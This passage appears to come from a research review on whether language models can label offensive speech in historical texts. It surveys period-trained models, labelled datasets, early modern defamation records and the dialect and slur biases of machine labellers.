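The untuned Qwen did badly on the missing-text questions because the wrong answers were often in modern prose, and it assigned these a higher probability than the correct ones. Tuning mostly fixed that, but the model's knowledge score fell slightly, so it apparently learned how people wrote in 1900 without learning more about what they knew.

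Pretraining on old text raised talkie's scores on all three tasks above those of its modern twin. Tuning brought Qwen close to talkie on the missing-text task but left it well behind on the other two. Talkie has almost twice as many parameters as Qwen, so this comparison between tuning and pretraining is only rough.

### Recognising a period answer

Labelling is a recognition task, so low writing scores may understate how suitable models are for it. Underwood and colleagues tested recognition by showing each model its own answers that had scored under 0.5, each paired with the real answer. The reasoning models picked the real answer 71% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

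Recognition is probably easier than writing because one flaw is enough to reject a text, while a writer has to avoid every flaw. The model could also compare the text with the real answer, whereas a labeller usually has the harder task of judging one text at a time.

A simple model from psychology gives an idea of how much harder. Suppose that a model gives each text a noisy authenticity score, and that the scores of real and false texts follow two bell curves of the same width, with their centres d widths apart. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then:

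- accuracy when choosing between a real and a false text is Φ(d/√2);
- the best possible accuracy on single texts, when half of them are real, is Φ(d/2).

An accuracy of 84% in the paired test implies that d is 1.41, so the same model would be right about at most 76% of single texts. A paired accuracy of 71% implies at most 65% on single texts. It may therefore be better to ask a model to compare texts than to label them one by one. A historian could ask it which of two remarks a Protestant reader in 1650 would have resented more, then use a Bradley-Terry model to rank the remarks from its answers. Setting a threshold between harmless and toxic would still require some remarks whose effect on readers is known from other evidence.

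It is also unclear what the models recognised. All the wrong answers in this test were machine-written, and every model in the benchmark except the tuned GPT-4.1 scored below 33 out of 100 on a measure of how human its prose looked. A model could often have found the real answer just by noticing that the other one sounded like a chatbot, which would not help in an archive where people wrote everything.

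There is also some evidence of real historical knowledge. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5 four sentences that mentioned sleeves and asked which two came from an American ladies' magazine of the 1870s. It correctly rejected a machine-written sentence and a genuine one, which it placed in Britain around 1825 to 1835 because of words such as "pelisse" (a kind of coat). The demonstration was informal, but dating a text by its vocabulary is much closer to what a historical labeller would have to do.

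### Training only on old text

A fine-tuned model keeps most of what it learned from modern text. Pretraining only on old text should prevent this, but some modern material still gets in. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report that their model has information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, although they tried to remove everything written after 1930 from its training data. Such leaks can come from misdated documents or modern introductions to old books.

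Training talkie to hold a conversation introduced more modern influence. Levine and colleagues began with material from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade talkie's answers. They acknowledge that this made its behaviour anachronistic. An earlier version wrote in listicles after this process. A modern grader might also have changed what talkie treats as polite, which would be harder to spot and a serious problem for anyone studying the manners of the 1920s.

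Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, were stricter. They pretrained their model, TypewriterLM, on text from 1700 to 1913 and took every answer in its fine-tuning data from old documents. TypewriterLM could explain and date only 6.2% of the events before its cutoff, compared with 34.5% for talkie, though talkie is larger and was trained on almost five times as much text.

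Modern facts got into TypewriterLM too. One answer drew on the Civil Rights Act of 1964, because library catalogues may date a whole journal by the year of its first issue. Luo and colleagues warn that social values from after 1913 may also have leaked in and would be hard to detect. For toxicity labels, leaked values matter more than leaked facts. Even a trace of modern attitudes to race may keep a model from judging an insult as people did in 1910, whereas a leaked fact about the United Nations may not affect that judgement.

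Simple errors can also misdate texts. For *Lüshi-1840* (2026), Liu wanted a model trained only on Chinese texts written before 1840, and at first dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. After Liu repaired the corpus, accounts of events after 1840 were about 38% harder for the model to predict than accounts of earlier events, relative to a modern model. This shows which historical records the model had learned from, but it doesn't measure the model's norms.

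A more basic problem for a seventeenth-century model would be the lack of text. Most of TypewriterLM's corpus dates from 1800 to 1900. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) uses a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and talkie fits it exactly, with 260 billion tokens for 13 billion parameters. If a historian collected 2 billion tokens of seventeenth-century English, a model that followed the rule would have 100 million parameters, less than a hundredth of talkie's size.

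Kocur's models give an idea of what to expect at that scale. They were trained only on Polish text from 1800 to 1918, and the largest has 349 million parameters. It writes grammatical Polish with period spelling and has little knowledge of the later twentieth century. When prompted about the fall of the Berlin Wall, it dated the event to 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince. But in one of its stories a servant enters a room before knocking, and a model that makes such mistakes is unlikely to follow a quarrel between a guest and his host. For the seventeenth century, prompting or tuning a modern model is probably the only practical choice.

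### Models that reproduce old prejudices

Fine-tuning on unlabelled books can pass a period's stereotypes on to a model. For *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025), Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues fine-tuned three models separately on each decade of a set of 593 bestselling novels from the 1950s to the 2010s. They then had the models finish sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is", 50 times each.

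The share of responses that put women in leadership roles rose from 8% for models tuned on 1950s novels to 22% for those tuned on 2010s novels. Negative portrayals of Islam rose from 26% to 38% in the 2000s. Some of these changes are based on few responses. If the reported rise in female leaders from 4% to 12% in the 1990s comes from a single set of 50 responses, it is a change from two to six. Still, the models clearly learned something from the novels. After tuning on the 1950s books, 23% of the names in Llama 3's test responses also appeared in those books, compared with 0.4% before.

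Models trained only on old text show similar effects. Grigorian and Yaghoobian trained a model on writing from 1800 to 1875. It associates "progress" with "empire", "conquest" and "dominion", while a modern model associates the word with "improvement" and "invention". One of Kocur's models, given the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", produced a stock figure of the antisemitic press, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness.

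That prompt invited prejudice, so Kocur also used 2,577 neutral prompts. The largest model mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group in 320 of its continuations. Kocur read 32 of these and judged 3 (about 9%) to be prejudiced. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 24%.

Kocur also had five modern language models judge a nearly identical set of continuations by a written definition of prejudice. The highest rate at which they found prejudice was 6.3 times the lowest. This is a concern for anyone who labels old texts with a single modern model, because another model with the same instructions might find several times as much prejudice.

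A model that writes like an antisemitic newspaper has learned how such newspapers wrote about Jews, but not necessarily that Jewish readers found the articles insulting, or which other readers were embarrassed by them. Training on bestsellers has the same limitation. If novelists of the 1950s rarely made a woman the boss, we can infer something about what readers were used to, but not which remarks would have offended them. A prejudiced model can also mislabel text, for instance by treating a common insult as normal.

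### What did contemporaries disapprove of?

The table shows which of the four abilities each study measured. "Partly" means the study covered the ability indirectly or did not separate it from the others.

| Study | Style | Knowledge | Prejudice | Sense of offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwood and colleagues (2025), dating model | Yes | No | No | No |
| Underwood and colleagues (2025), experts | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
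| Underwood and colleagues (2026) | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Levine and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No |
| Luo and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No |
| Liu | No | Yes | No | No |
| Madhusudan and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No |
| Grigorian and Yaghoobian | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Kocur | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The 2026 benchmark partly covers offence. Its dialogue questions require some idea of manners, such as how a young person would speak to a parent, but none of them is about whether a remark would have offended anyone.

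The study closest to the topic of offence is about moral approval. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) asked talkie and GPT-5.5 to complete 12 sentences adapted from old opinion polls. One, based on a 1936 question, describes a married woman who takes a paid job although her husband can support her. The models had to call this good, bad or neither, and give a reason.

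The old polls recorded what people approved of, so they could serve as a rough check on the model. But the earliest date from 1936, years after talkie's cutoff, and opinions may have changed in between. So talkie's answers could differ from the poll results and still be right about the 1920s.

Yakura and colleagues built the test to study people living now. Their 240 participants tried to guess a model's verdicts, and those given talkie came away with a lower opinion of the morals of a century ago. The researchers say that such a conversation can't establish what people of the period believed. For each item, they also chose one answer from repeated samples, partly because it was clear and easy to guess, so the chosen answers don't show how often talkie contradicted itself. Disapproving of a wife's job is also a different kind of judgement from finding a word offensive.

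Underwood and colleagues suggest an experiment better suited to toxicity research. They would take advice from a 1910 conduct book and measure the probability a model assigns to each piece when the prompt names different dates, countries and kinds of writing. Conduct books are about what people ought to do, so this would test injunctive norms. A historian could do the same with seventeenth-century books of manners, many of which cover how a guest should behave at table.

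The researchers don't think any model they tested is good enough for this yet. The experiment also requires measuring the probability a model assigns to a whole sentence, which is hard to do meaningfully for closed commercial models and for models that reason before they answer. Those models currently contain the most information about the past.

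## How can labels be checked when nobody from the era is alive?

Researchers can't ask readers from 1650 whether a label is wrong, as they can with a forum's members. They have to check labels on old texts against the judgement of people living now or records of people taking offence at the time. Existing labelled historical collections rely almost entirely on living people and models, and most of their labels address a different question from the one a historian would ask.

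A museum rewriting its captions needs to know what offends readers today, as does a company filtering old books before training a model on them. The 2023 proposal is instead about what offended a text's first readers. Even careful labels of what offends readers today can't confirm that a model has learned a past era's norms.

### Labels made for present-day readers

In *Capturing Contentiousness*, Brate, Nesterov and colleagues (2021) set out to help museums and archives find outdated language. They took 2,715 snippets from Dutch newspapers of 1890 to 1941 and asked people whether a given word in each was "contentious", meaning inappropriate or sensitive. Humanities scholars labelled 150 snippets, and 416 crowdworkers labelled 2,570, for 21,800 judgements in all.

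Agreement among the crowdworkers was modest. Their median Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.39 across groups of snippets, leaving out answers such as "I don't know". The scholars agreed with each other more, with alphas of 0.46, 0.50 and 0.65 in their three groups. Five snippets on which the scholars were unanimous served as control questions for the crowd. At least 93% of crowdworkers agreed with the scholars on three of these, but only 40% and 56% did on the other two.

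Whether labellers found a word contentious often depended on the surrounding sentence. Of the 91 words, 52 were contentious to most labellers in some snippets but not in others. For example, "barbarians" was contentious when it described foreigners as uncivilised, but not when a socialist writer promised revenge without "the barbarians' weapons".

According to Cultural AI's dataset card for the *Contentious Contexts Corpus* (2021), its makers changed the answer "contentious" to "contentious according to current standards" after a trial run. This made the question clearer, but it also means the labels are not evidence of what readers objected to in 1900. *Tracing Colonial Discourse in Dutch Historical Newspapers* (Zhu, Paccosi and van Erp, 2025) also starts from terms that heritage institutions now consider problematic.

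*LLMs as annotators* (Zhao, Siro and Hollink, 2026) tested two language models on the Dutch snippets. The models came close to human agreement on explicit cases, but they flagged too many identity-related and colonial terms and missed figurative uses. Even a model that matched the human labels perfectly would only have reproduced Dutch opinion of about 2021.

The largest collection has had the least human checking. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) used Llama 3.1 to score 2 million passages so that they could filter old public-domain texts for training language models. The passages were in nine languages and mostly from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The model rated each one from 0 to 3 on racism, sexism, religious bias, bias against disabled people, and violence. People labelled only 15 passages, which the researchers used to choose the model and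 refine its instructions. Even if Llama had matched the people on all 15, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 18%, or 360,000 passages.

Arnett and colleagues then trained a smaller classifier on Llama's labels and tested it on about 133,000 more of those labels, so the results show how well it imitates Llama. Its accuracy on disability was 98.5%, but 97.9% of the training passages had a disability score of 0, so a program that always answered 0 would probably be almost as accurate.

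The human raters ignored slurs when scoring so that particular words wouldn't sway them. This made sense because "bitch" in one collection of old newspapers always meant a female dog or another animal. But a labeller who ignores slurs and looks for modern categories of prejudice would probably give 0 to a passage in which one gentleman calls another a coward, an insult that could lead to a duel in the 1630s.

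### How HALTT got from 21,263 words to 19

*HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) tried to cover both the past and the present. It is a list of English words that have both a harmless and an insulting sense, and whose use has changed over time. The researchers built it in six steps.

1. They merged nine existing lists of abusive words, which gave 21,263 candidates.
2. They removed very short words, plurals and words without a usable Wiktionary entry, leaving 6,696.
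3. They kept words with both a derogatory and a neutral sense in Wiktionary that appeared at least four times in each of two corpora. One corpus has about 50 million American newspaper articles from 1770 to 1964. The other has a similar number of online posts from 2001 to 2024, mostly from extremist forums. They also removed very common words, leaving 2,503.
4. A small model, Qwen3-4B, read each word's definitions without seeing the word, and said whether at least one was offensive and at least one was not. This left 522.
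5. Two Google models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, judged the words in two roles, an early twentieth-century linguist and a modern one. Words that were offensive in only one role stayed on the list, if both models had picked them. This left 23.
6. The researchers read the definitions and up to ten passages per word from each corpus. They removed four words, leaving 19, including "snowflake", "scab" and "wench".

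Hiding each word is a clever way to stop a model from relying on the word's modern associations, but Franzese and colleagues' filter may have removed many words that qualified. Wiktionary's tags had already established that each word had an offensive and a neutral sense, so a perfect judge would have kept nearly all 2,503. One version of the prompt, with worked examples and quotations, kept 2,427. They considered this too weak a filter and chose the version that removed 79%, which gave them a manageable list.

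They decided against letting a model judge everything by itself, both because it would have taken too long and because models are biased by their modern training text and moderation policies. Models tend to treat a word that is offensive today as if it always had been. This bias is a good reason for caution, but the fifth step still relies on a model's judgments about the early twentieth century.

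The models' selections varied widely between runs. Two runs of the same model overlapped by about 20% on average, and single runs of the two different models by about 5%. If overlap means shared words divided by all the distinct words on the two lists, two lists of 12 words with 4 in common overlap by 20%. The researchers therefore ran each model ten times and pooled its answers, which gave 48 words from one model and 36 from the other, with 23 in common. Two random selections of those sizes from 522 words would share about three, so the overlap is clearly not due to chance. It could still reflect a shared modern misconception, since both models come from one company and had the same instructions.

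As a safeguard, Franzese and colleagues tracked five words they knew should qualify, and all five survived. But the instructions for the historical role listed "snowflake", one of the five, and "retarded", another of the final 19 words, as examples of inoffensive words. This gave the models half of the answer for both.

The final manual check could easily miss old insults. "Scab" appears 2,588 times in the newspapers. If 10% of those uses were insults to strikebreakers, a random sample of ten passages would include none of them 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Strikers were already calling people scabs in the nineteenth century, so treating the word's past as neutral is misleading.

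All 19 words moved from harmless to offensive. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to their sources. Newspaper editors kept most abuse out of print, apart from the occasional quotation, while the modern corpus contains a lot of it. A word that people used as a spoken insult in 1850 can therefore look harmless in the newspapers. The limit on common words would also almost certainly exclude "nice", the 2023 paper's example of a word that lost its insulting sense.

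### Historians as labellers

*Towards Detecting Lexical Change of Hate Speech in Historical Data* (Hoeken, Spliethoff and colleagues, 2023) used specialists in medieval and early modern history as labellers. The texts were English religious writings from two Protestant periods, 1530 to 1552 and 1580 to 1603, when pamphleteers regularly abused Catholics. The researchers chose 100 nouns and ten pairs of sentences for each. One historian rated how hateful the noun was in each of the 1,000 pairs, and a second did the same for half of the nouns.

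The two historians' ratings had a kappa of only 0.315. Of the same 50 nouns, 7 counted as hateful under one historian's ratings and 35 under the other's. The scoring rule exaggerates this gap, because a noun counted as hateful if even one of its roughly 14 rated sentences was "weakly hateful". If hateful ratings were spread evenly, a historian who gave them to 1% of sentences would label 13% of nouns hateful, and one who gave them to 8% would label 69%, which is close to the actual 14% and 70%. The historians may therefore have differed mainly in how strict they were, but a dataset maker would still have to choose between two very different sets of labels.

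Experts' disagreement about 1590 is unsurprising, since other experts found it hard to say what was plausible for 1914. A historian did better at the easier task of reviewing a list of words instead of rating sentences from scratch. Hoeken and colleagues used a language model trained on historical English to list the 25 most hateful nouns from each period. The historian checked the lists against historical dictionaries and the original passages, and confirmed all but one to three words per period. But reviewing a list can't reveal words the model missed, such as "foxes", which Protestants used as a metaphor for their opponents.

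People from the era sometimes ranked insults in their own words. In John Foxe's 1563 martyr history, Hoeken and colleagues found a speaker who "had rather be counted a king foolish and simple" than a tyrant or a seeker of blood. A historian who had a model compare remarks in pairs could use statements like this to test its ranking without relying on modern opinion.

| Resource | Size | Labellers | Agreement | Offensive when? |
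|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brate and colleagues | 2,715 snippets, 1890–1941 | Scholars and 416 crowdworkers | Median alpha 0.39 | Now |
| Arnett and colleagues | 2 million passages | Llama 3.1 | Compared with people on 15 passages | Now |
| Franzese and colleagues | 19 words | Models, then the researchers | 20% between runs, 5% between models | Now, with a model's guess about the past |
| Hoeken and colleagues | 1,000 sentence pairs, 1530–1603 | Two historians | Kappa 0.315 | Then |

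The historians' labels are the closest to what the 2023 proposal needs, but they record how hostile a writer seems to have been, not whether Catholic readers were hurt or Protestant readers disapproved.

### An insult at Weyhill fair

Some of the best evidence of what caused offence in seventeenth-century England comes from lawsuits, because people who felt insulted could sue and clerks wrote down what the witnesses said. *Case 12*, from Court Depositions of South West England, is one example. In the autumn of 1639, Thomas Hayter, a shoemaker, was drinking in a booth at Weyhill fair, where Elizabeth Blitham, aged 18 or 19, was helping to serve. He called her a whore, and she sued him for defamation. Three witnesses gave evidence in January 1640.

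The witnesses remembered different words. William Gilbert, who kept the booth, said that Hayter called Blitham "whore" and "dirty whore". His wife Alice added "base whore", and Amy Due, who also worked there, added "rotten whore". They also disagreed about what caused the outburst. William thought Hayter was annoyed to hear the women planning to have music, while Alice and Amy said that Blitham had refused to drink with him. A cautious dataset maker would use only the words that all three reported.

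The labeller, whether a person or a model, should see those words and be told that a customer at a fair in 1639 said them angrily to an unmarried young woman serving drinks. The dataset maker has to withhold her reaction and the lawsuit from the labeller, because they are needed to check the label. A sensible label would be "norm breach, seriously offensive to the woman".

Blitham asked the others to bear witness and said she would have revenge "if there were any law in England". She then sued, and the editors of the depositions note that people could sue over the word "whore" in the church courts. A label can therefore be checked against evidence that she was upset and that an institution recognised the word as a wrong. Berezin and colleagues' later framework requires the same two things, stress and a perceived violation.

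Other parts of the record are weaker evidence than they look. All three witnesses said the words were "to the hurt and discredit" of Blitham, probably because they were answering the same written allegations. A model that counted these as three emotional reactions would be wrong, because the phrase is a legal formula. The witnesses weren't independent either. Two were married to each other, Blitham's sister lived with them, and Alice had forgotten about Hayter until the sister asked. The record contains no verdict, though a verdict might have shown only whether the court believed the witnesses.

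The bigger problem is that this test is too easy. "Whore" is still an insult, so a model that had learned nothing about the 1630s would pass. A harder item from the same depositions is "young wench", which the witnesses call a woman in Hayter's company. The editors explain the phrase as simply meaning a young woman, but HALTT lists "wench" as now derogatory.

The Court of Chivalry, which heard gentlemen's complaints about insults to their honour, provides harder items of the opposite kind. In one case on British History Online's *The Court of Chivalry 1634-1640*, a man complained of being called a "coward" and a "base gentleman", which he said were "provocative of a duel". In another, from 1638, Cust and Hopper's *675 Walley v Whittrow* reports that the defendant said the phrase "lick spiggit rascall" had provoked him.

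| | Insult in the 1630s | Harmless in the 1630s |
|---|---|---|
| **Insult now** | "whore" | "wench" |
| **Mild now** | "base" | "young woman" |

Suppose a test has 100 remarks, and present and past standards agree on 80 of them. A model that applies only present standards will score 80% overall but get the other 20 remarks wrong. A model's score on those 20 therefore shows whether it has learned anything about the period.

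Lawsuits also supply only remarks that somebody complained about, so a model that flagged everything would find every insult in them. The test needs harmless remarks too, and witnesses' descriptions of bystanders are a good source because a witness had little reason to insult a stranger.

### When the speaker was joking

Historical pragmatics, the study of how people in the past used language in particular situations, helps here because the same word could be a joke or an attack. Withington, in *Food and Drink*, describes how Edward Clint called Emma Clark, a maid in a York alehouse, a whore while complaining about a herring in 1598. One witness said he did it "in merriment". According to that witness, Clint's companion James Denning warned him that the word would "hold plea in our court", meaning that Clark could sue, and Clint answered that he was laughing at her and meant no harm. Clark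 and her mistress, who had hit him in the face, still sued him.

Denning's warning is unusually good evidence of a norm because he was neither the speaker nor the target, and he gave it before anyone sued. But the warning survives only in later testimony, and it may show that he knew the law rather than that he disapproved. Clint's defence is a reason not to treat laughter as proof of friendly banter. In *Case 20* of Court Depositions of South West England, George Cornish stood at a butcher's window and repeatedly called Hannah Culliford a whore while laughing at her. A model that had learned from forums that laughter means approval would mislabel both cases.

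### Whose complaints are missing

Each kind of record leaves out people who had reason to complain.

| Source | What it shows | Who is mostly missing |
|---|---|---|
| Church court suits | Insults that someone thought worth suing over, often sexual ones | The poorest people |
| Court of Chivalry | Insults to gentlemen's honour | Everyone below the gentry |
| Libel prosecutions and censorship | Words that officials or prominent people wanted to suppress | Groups that the authorities disliked |
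| Dictionaries | Meanings found in surviving texts | People whose speech nobody wrote down |
| Private letters | Quarrels that never reached a court | People who couldn't write |

Wilkinson's doctoral thesis found that the poorest people could not bring cases in the church courts, and that women appeared there increasingly often as plaintiffs, defendants and witnesses. Lawyers asked witnesses what they were worth in order to discredit the poor ones. One witness, Amy Due, had to answer that she had nothing except what her friends would give her.

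Rank may also have affected which insults the authorities punished. Alpha History, a popular history site, quotes a Kent record from 1640 in which magistrates fined a man and made him apologise for calling a gentleman "rogue and rascal". It would be risky to conclude that "rascal" was equally serious between two labourers, who were less likely to end up in such a record.

A historian who used records from only one court would get a distorted list of insults. In principle, someone called a whore sued in a church court and someone called a thief sued in a secular one, though people often ignored the distinction. Church records alone would therefore make sexual insults look more common than they were.

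Libel prosecutions show what people with access to power wanted punished. History Today's *The Tudor War on Libel* recounts a case that a vicar, Henry Cunde, brought in 1605 to the Star Chamber, where the king's councillors sat as judges. The evidence included petitions and witness statements, so such cases can be as detailed as defamation suits. But a Protestant government had little reason to suppress a pamphlet that abused Catholics, so we can't tell how Catholic readers took such a pamphlet from the fact that censors left it alone.

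Many records have also disappeared. The Court of Chivalry handled well over a thousand cases between 1634 and 1640, according to the Institute of Historical Research's *The Court of Chivalry 1634-1640* (2017). Historians have recovered details of 738 of them, usually with only a fraction of the papers surviving.

Changes in the number of suits are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Times Higher Education reports that the historian Robert Shoemaker used defamation cases to trace a decline in public insults in London since the reign of Charles I. But suits may have declined because people insulted each other less, minded insults less, or found the courts less useful. Shoemaker says that being called a whore or a thief in the street used to matter far more than it does now. Court records are therefore better for checking individual labels than for estimating how much toxic speech a period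 had.

In the invented letter of 1650, a host threw out a guest for calling him a Jesuit. His reaction would be especially hard to check because the Court of Chivalry had closed in December 1640 and the church courts had stopped working during the Civil War. A historian would have to look for the same insult in private letters, or in suits from before 1640 or after the church courts reopened in the 1660s. The war had a lot to do with religion, so "Jesuit" may well have been a more dangerous word in 1650 than in either of those periods.

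## Which biases does a machine labeller inherit?

A machine labeller can inherit errors from its base model, its tuning corpus, the examples in its prompt, or the reactions it treats as evidence. These errors tend to run in one direction, so labelling more text doesn't average them out.

### Dialect and the base model

A fine-tuned labeller starts with the standards its base model learned in pretraining and later safety training. Tuning on a community's writing may barely change them. In the r/BlackPeopleTwitter experiment, Llama's direct labels were about as inaccurate after tuning as before.

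An older detector picked up bias against a dialect from its training data. In 2019, Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on the collection of about 25,000 tweets that began with a list of hateful terms. In that collection, tweets in African-American English were much more likely to be labelled "offensive" (a correlation of 0.42). The classifier learned this association and wrongly marked 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in that dialect as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English.

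Yet the classifier was more accurate on African-American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%). Presumably most of the tweets in African-American English were labelled offensive, so a classifier that overused that label was usually right. Comparing accuracy alone would have suggested that the classifier favoured the dialect.

Language models have a similar bias, and direct questions can fail to reveal it. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 models by giving them texts in African-American English and in standard American English and asking what the writers were like. The models associated African-American English with words such as "lazy", "rude" and "aggressive". These associations were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists had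 recorded, including those from 1933. Yet when asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive descriptions. Training on human feedback had widened this gap between what the models said openly and how they judged the dialect, so asking a labeller about its prejudices is a poor test.

Feedback training may even add to the problem. It often relies on a reward model, which scores possible answers by how much people would like them. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on African-American texts, and often gave the mainstream version of a text a higher score.

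More recent models still have the bias. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 20 messages written in both dialects with the same content. Eighteen labelled the African-American version toxic more often, and the average gap was 9 percentage points. Törnberg created the dialect versions by applying grammatical rules, so the gap may differ for natural posts. But the bias was consistent enough across nine companies' models that switching to another company's model is not much of a remedy.

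Names had much smaller effects. Texts with names common among Black Americans were only about 1 point more likely to be called aggressive. Developers may have worked harder on biases that are easy to audit, so dialect would be the bigger concern for anyone labelling forum posts.

Safety training can also leave a dataset incomplete. In Törnberg's experiment with names, Claude Haiku 4.5 returned only about 70% of the answers, because safety systems blocked questions about negative traits. The Gemini models returned 75% to 80% in the dialect experiment. If a labeller refuses to judge the nastiest posts, a dataset that drops the refusals will lack the clearest cases. Counting every refusal as "toxic" would instead add false positives.

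### Reclaimed words

Members of some groups use slurs aimed at them as terms of pride or friendship, which linguists call reclaiming a word. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) built a test from 109 tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They replaced the slur in each tweet with others, such as "queer", "fag" and "dyke". Six transgender and non-binary labellers judged 15.5% of the resulting posts harmful if a member of the targeted group had written them, and 82.4% harmful if an outsider had.

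The models' scores depended too much on which slur a post contained. With a plain prompt, the choice of slur explained at least 19% of the variation in their scores, but at most 5% of the variation in the human labels. On 464 posts whose wording showed that the author was an insider, no model had an F1 above 0.24.

That figure makes the models look slightly worse than they were. Judging by the reported recall, only about 15 of the 464 posts were harmful, so even a modest rate of false alarms would make the F1 low. With the plain prompt, Llama 2 wrongly flagged roughly 45% of the harmless posts. When the prompt identified the author as an insider and included four worked examples, this fell to about 15%, but the F1 rose only from 0.11 to 0.23. Still, few dataset makers would accept 15% false alarms, and many posts don't reveal who wrote them.

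In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight newer systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (a slur for gay men) or the b-word. The systems agreed poorly with community members' labels, with kappas between −0.10 and 0.30. WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model beat that, both with definitions added to the prompt.

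The systems did worst on the n-word, where nearly every kappa was below zero, but the labels for those posts were also the least reliable. Agreement among the community members, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.06 for the n-word, compared with 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word. The systems' results fell in roughly the same order, so some of the apparent bias may be noise in the labels. The labellers were also told to assume that the author was an insider, and the systems apparently were not. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 are now old models, so the results are little evidence of how the best current ones would do.

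Giving the systems definitions helped four of them and hurt two. Google's ShieldGemma improved most, from an F1 of 0.45 to 0.64, after Chance and Chang told it that reclaimed language was not a violation. Its average estimate of how likely a post was to break the rules fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. It may have separated the two slightly better, but it mostly became more lenient, so it would miss more real abuse.

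### What the corpus leaves out

A model can only learn a group's norms from people whose writing survives. The bestsellers that Madhusudan and colleagues used to tune models on each decade came mostly from white, male, heterosexual and Christian authors. The researchers could include only books accessible online, which left 64 for the 1950s and 97 for the 1990s. They argue that the tuned models' biases came mainly from the books rather than the base model. That is compatible with the evidence on dialect, because a model can learn a decade's ideas about women's jobs and still be biased against African-American English.

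The problem is much worse for the seventeenth century, when few people got into print. A model tuned on sermons and pamphlets would at best learn what offended clergymen and polemicists.

Online corpora have a different gap, because moderators have deleted some of the posts. Suppose a forum's members write 1,000 posts, 50 of them abusive, and moderators delete 45 of the 50. A later download contains 955 posts, 5 of them abusive. A model tuned on these posts gets almost no examples of what the community rejects. It may treat the remaining five as acceptable, though the moderators may just have missed them. If the same people had written the same posts on an unmoderated forum, the training data would include all 50 abusive posts, and the model might learn that abuse is normal. The two models would label posts differently even though the members' opinions were identical.

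Researchers can sometimes recover deleted posts from an archive, as NormVio did for Reddit. This works only if someone copied the posts before they were deleted, and it is hard to justify when users deleted their own posts.

Giving more weight to rare voices has limits too. If women wrote 10 of 1,000 pamphlets, counting each of theirs 50 times would raise women's share of the training text from 1% to 34% (500 of 1,490). But that share would still come from only ten pamphlets, each making up over 3% of the training text. One author's peculiar dislikes could then pass for the norms of women in general.

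### The examples in the prompt

Present-day researchers would write the hand-made examples that Berezin and colleagues suggest. A handful of examples can teach a model both which insults to look for and how severe an insult has to be to count as toxic, and it's difficult to change one without changing the other.

Dorn and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 four worked examples, which made it more accurate on posts by insiders. But its recall on posts by outsiders fell to 0.53, from 0.80 with a prompt that only stated who the author was. The model had apparently learned to be more tolerant of slurs in general. The same examples didn't have this side effect on Llama 2, so a dataset maker can't assume that examples tested on one model will suit another.

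It can also be unclear which part of a prompt causes a bias. When the model kept nearly all the candidate words under one prompt, Franzese and colleagues blamed the dictionary quotations in it. But that prompt also contained two worked examples that the stricter prompt lacked, and these may have contributed.

The models' explanations are not a reliable check on this influence, because they may only repeat the wording of the prompt. After Chance and Chang added definitions, the explanations for all three slurs used many words from those definitions, such as "camaraderie" and "pride". Descriptions that the models had previously produced on their own, such as "affectionately" for the b-word, disappeared.

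A better check is to have several people write separate sets of examples and label the corpus with each set. If a label changes with the set, a person should review it. The changes could be large, since even the two historians who judged Protestant religious texts differed widely. But labels that stay the same may still reflect assumptions that all the modern writers share.

### The people who reply

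Labels based on reactions inherit the audience's prejudices as well as its norms. If a forum is hostile to women, a detector trained on such labels from it could remove women's posts and leave the insults against them.

One remedy is to give each group's replies equal weight. That requires knowing who belongs to which group. Members may have good reasons to keep this private, and guessing it from their writing style would bring back the dialect problem. Weighting also can't recover the replies of people who have left.

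### One answer for a whole group

Even a labeller without prejudice against a group may treat its members as if they all agreed. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared four language models with 3,200 people across 16 identities. They asked the models to answer as, say, a woman or a person with impaired vision, then compared the answers with those of real members of the group and of outsiders imitating members.

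When the questions were about life with a given identity, the models' answers often resembled those of the outsiders. For people with impaired vision, this happened in 18 of 24 comparisons. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration while playing a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". The researchers think this happens because text about a group often comes from outsiders, while members rarely mention their identity when they write about other things.

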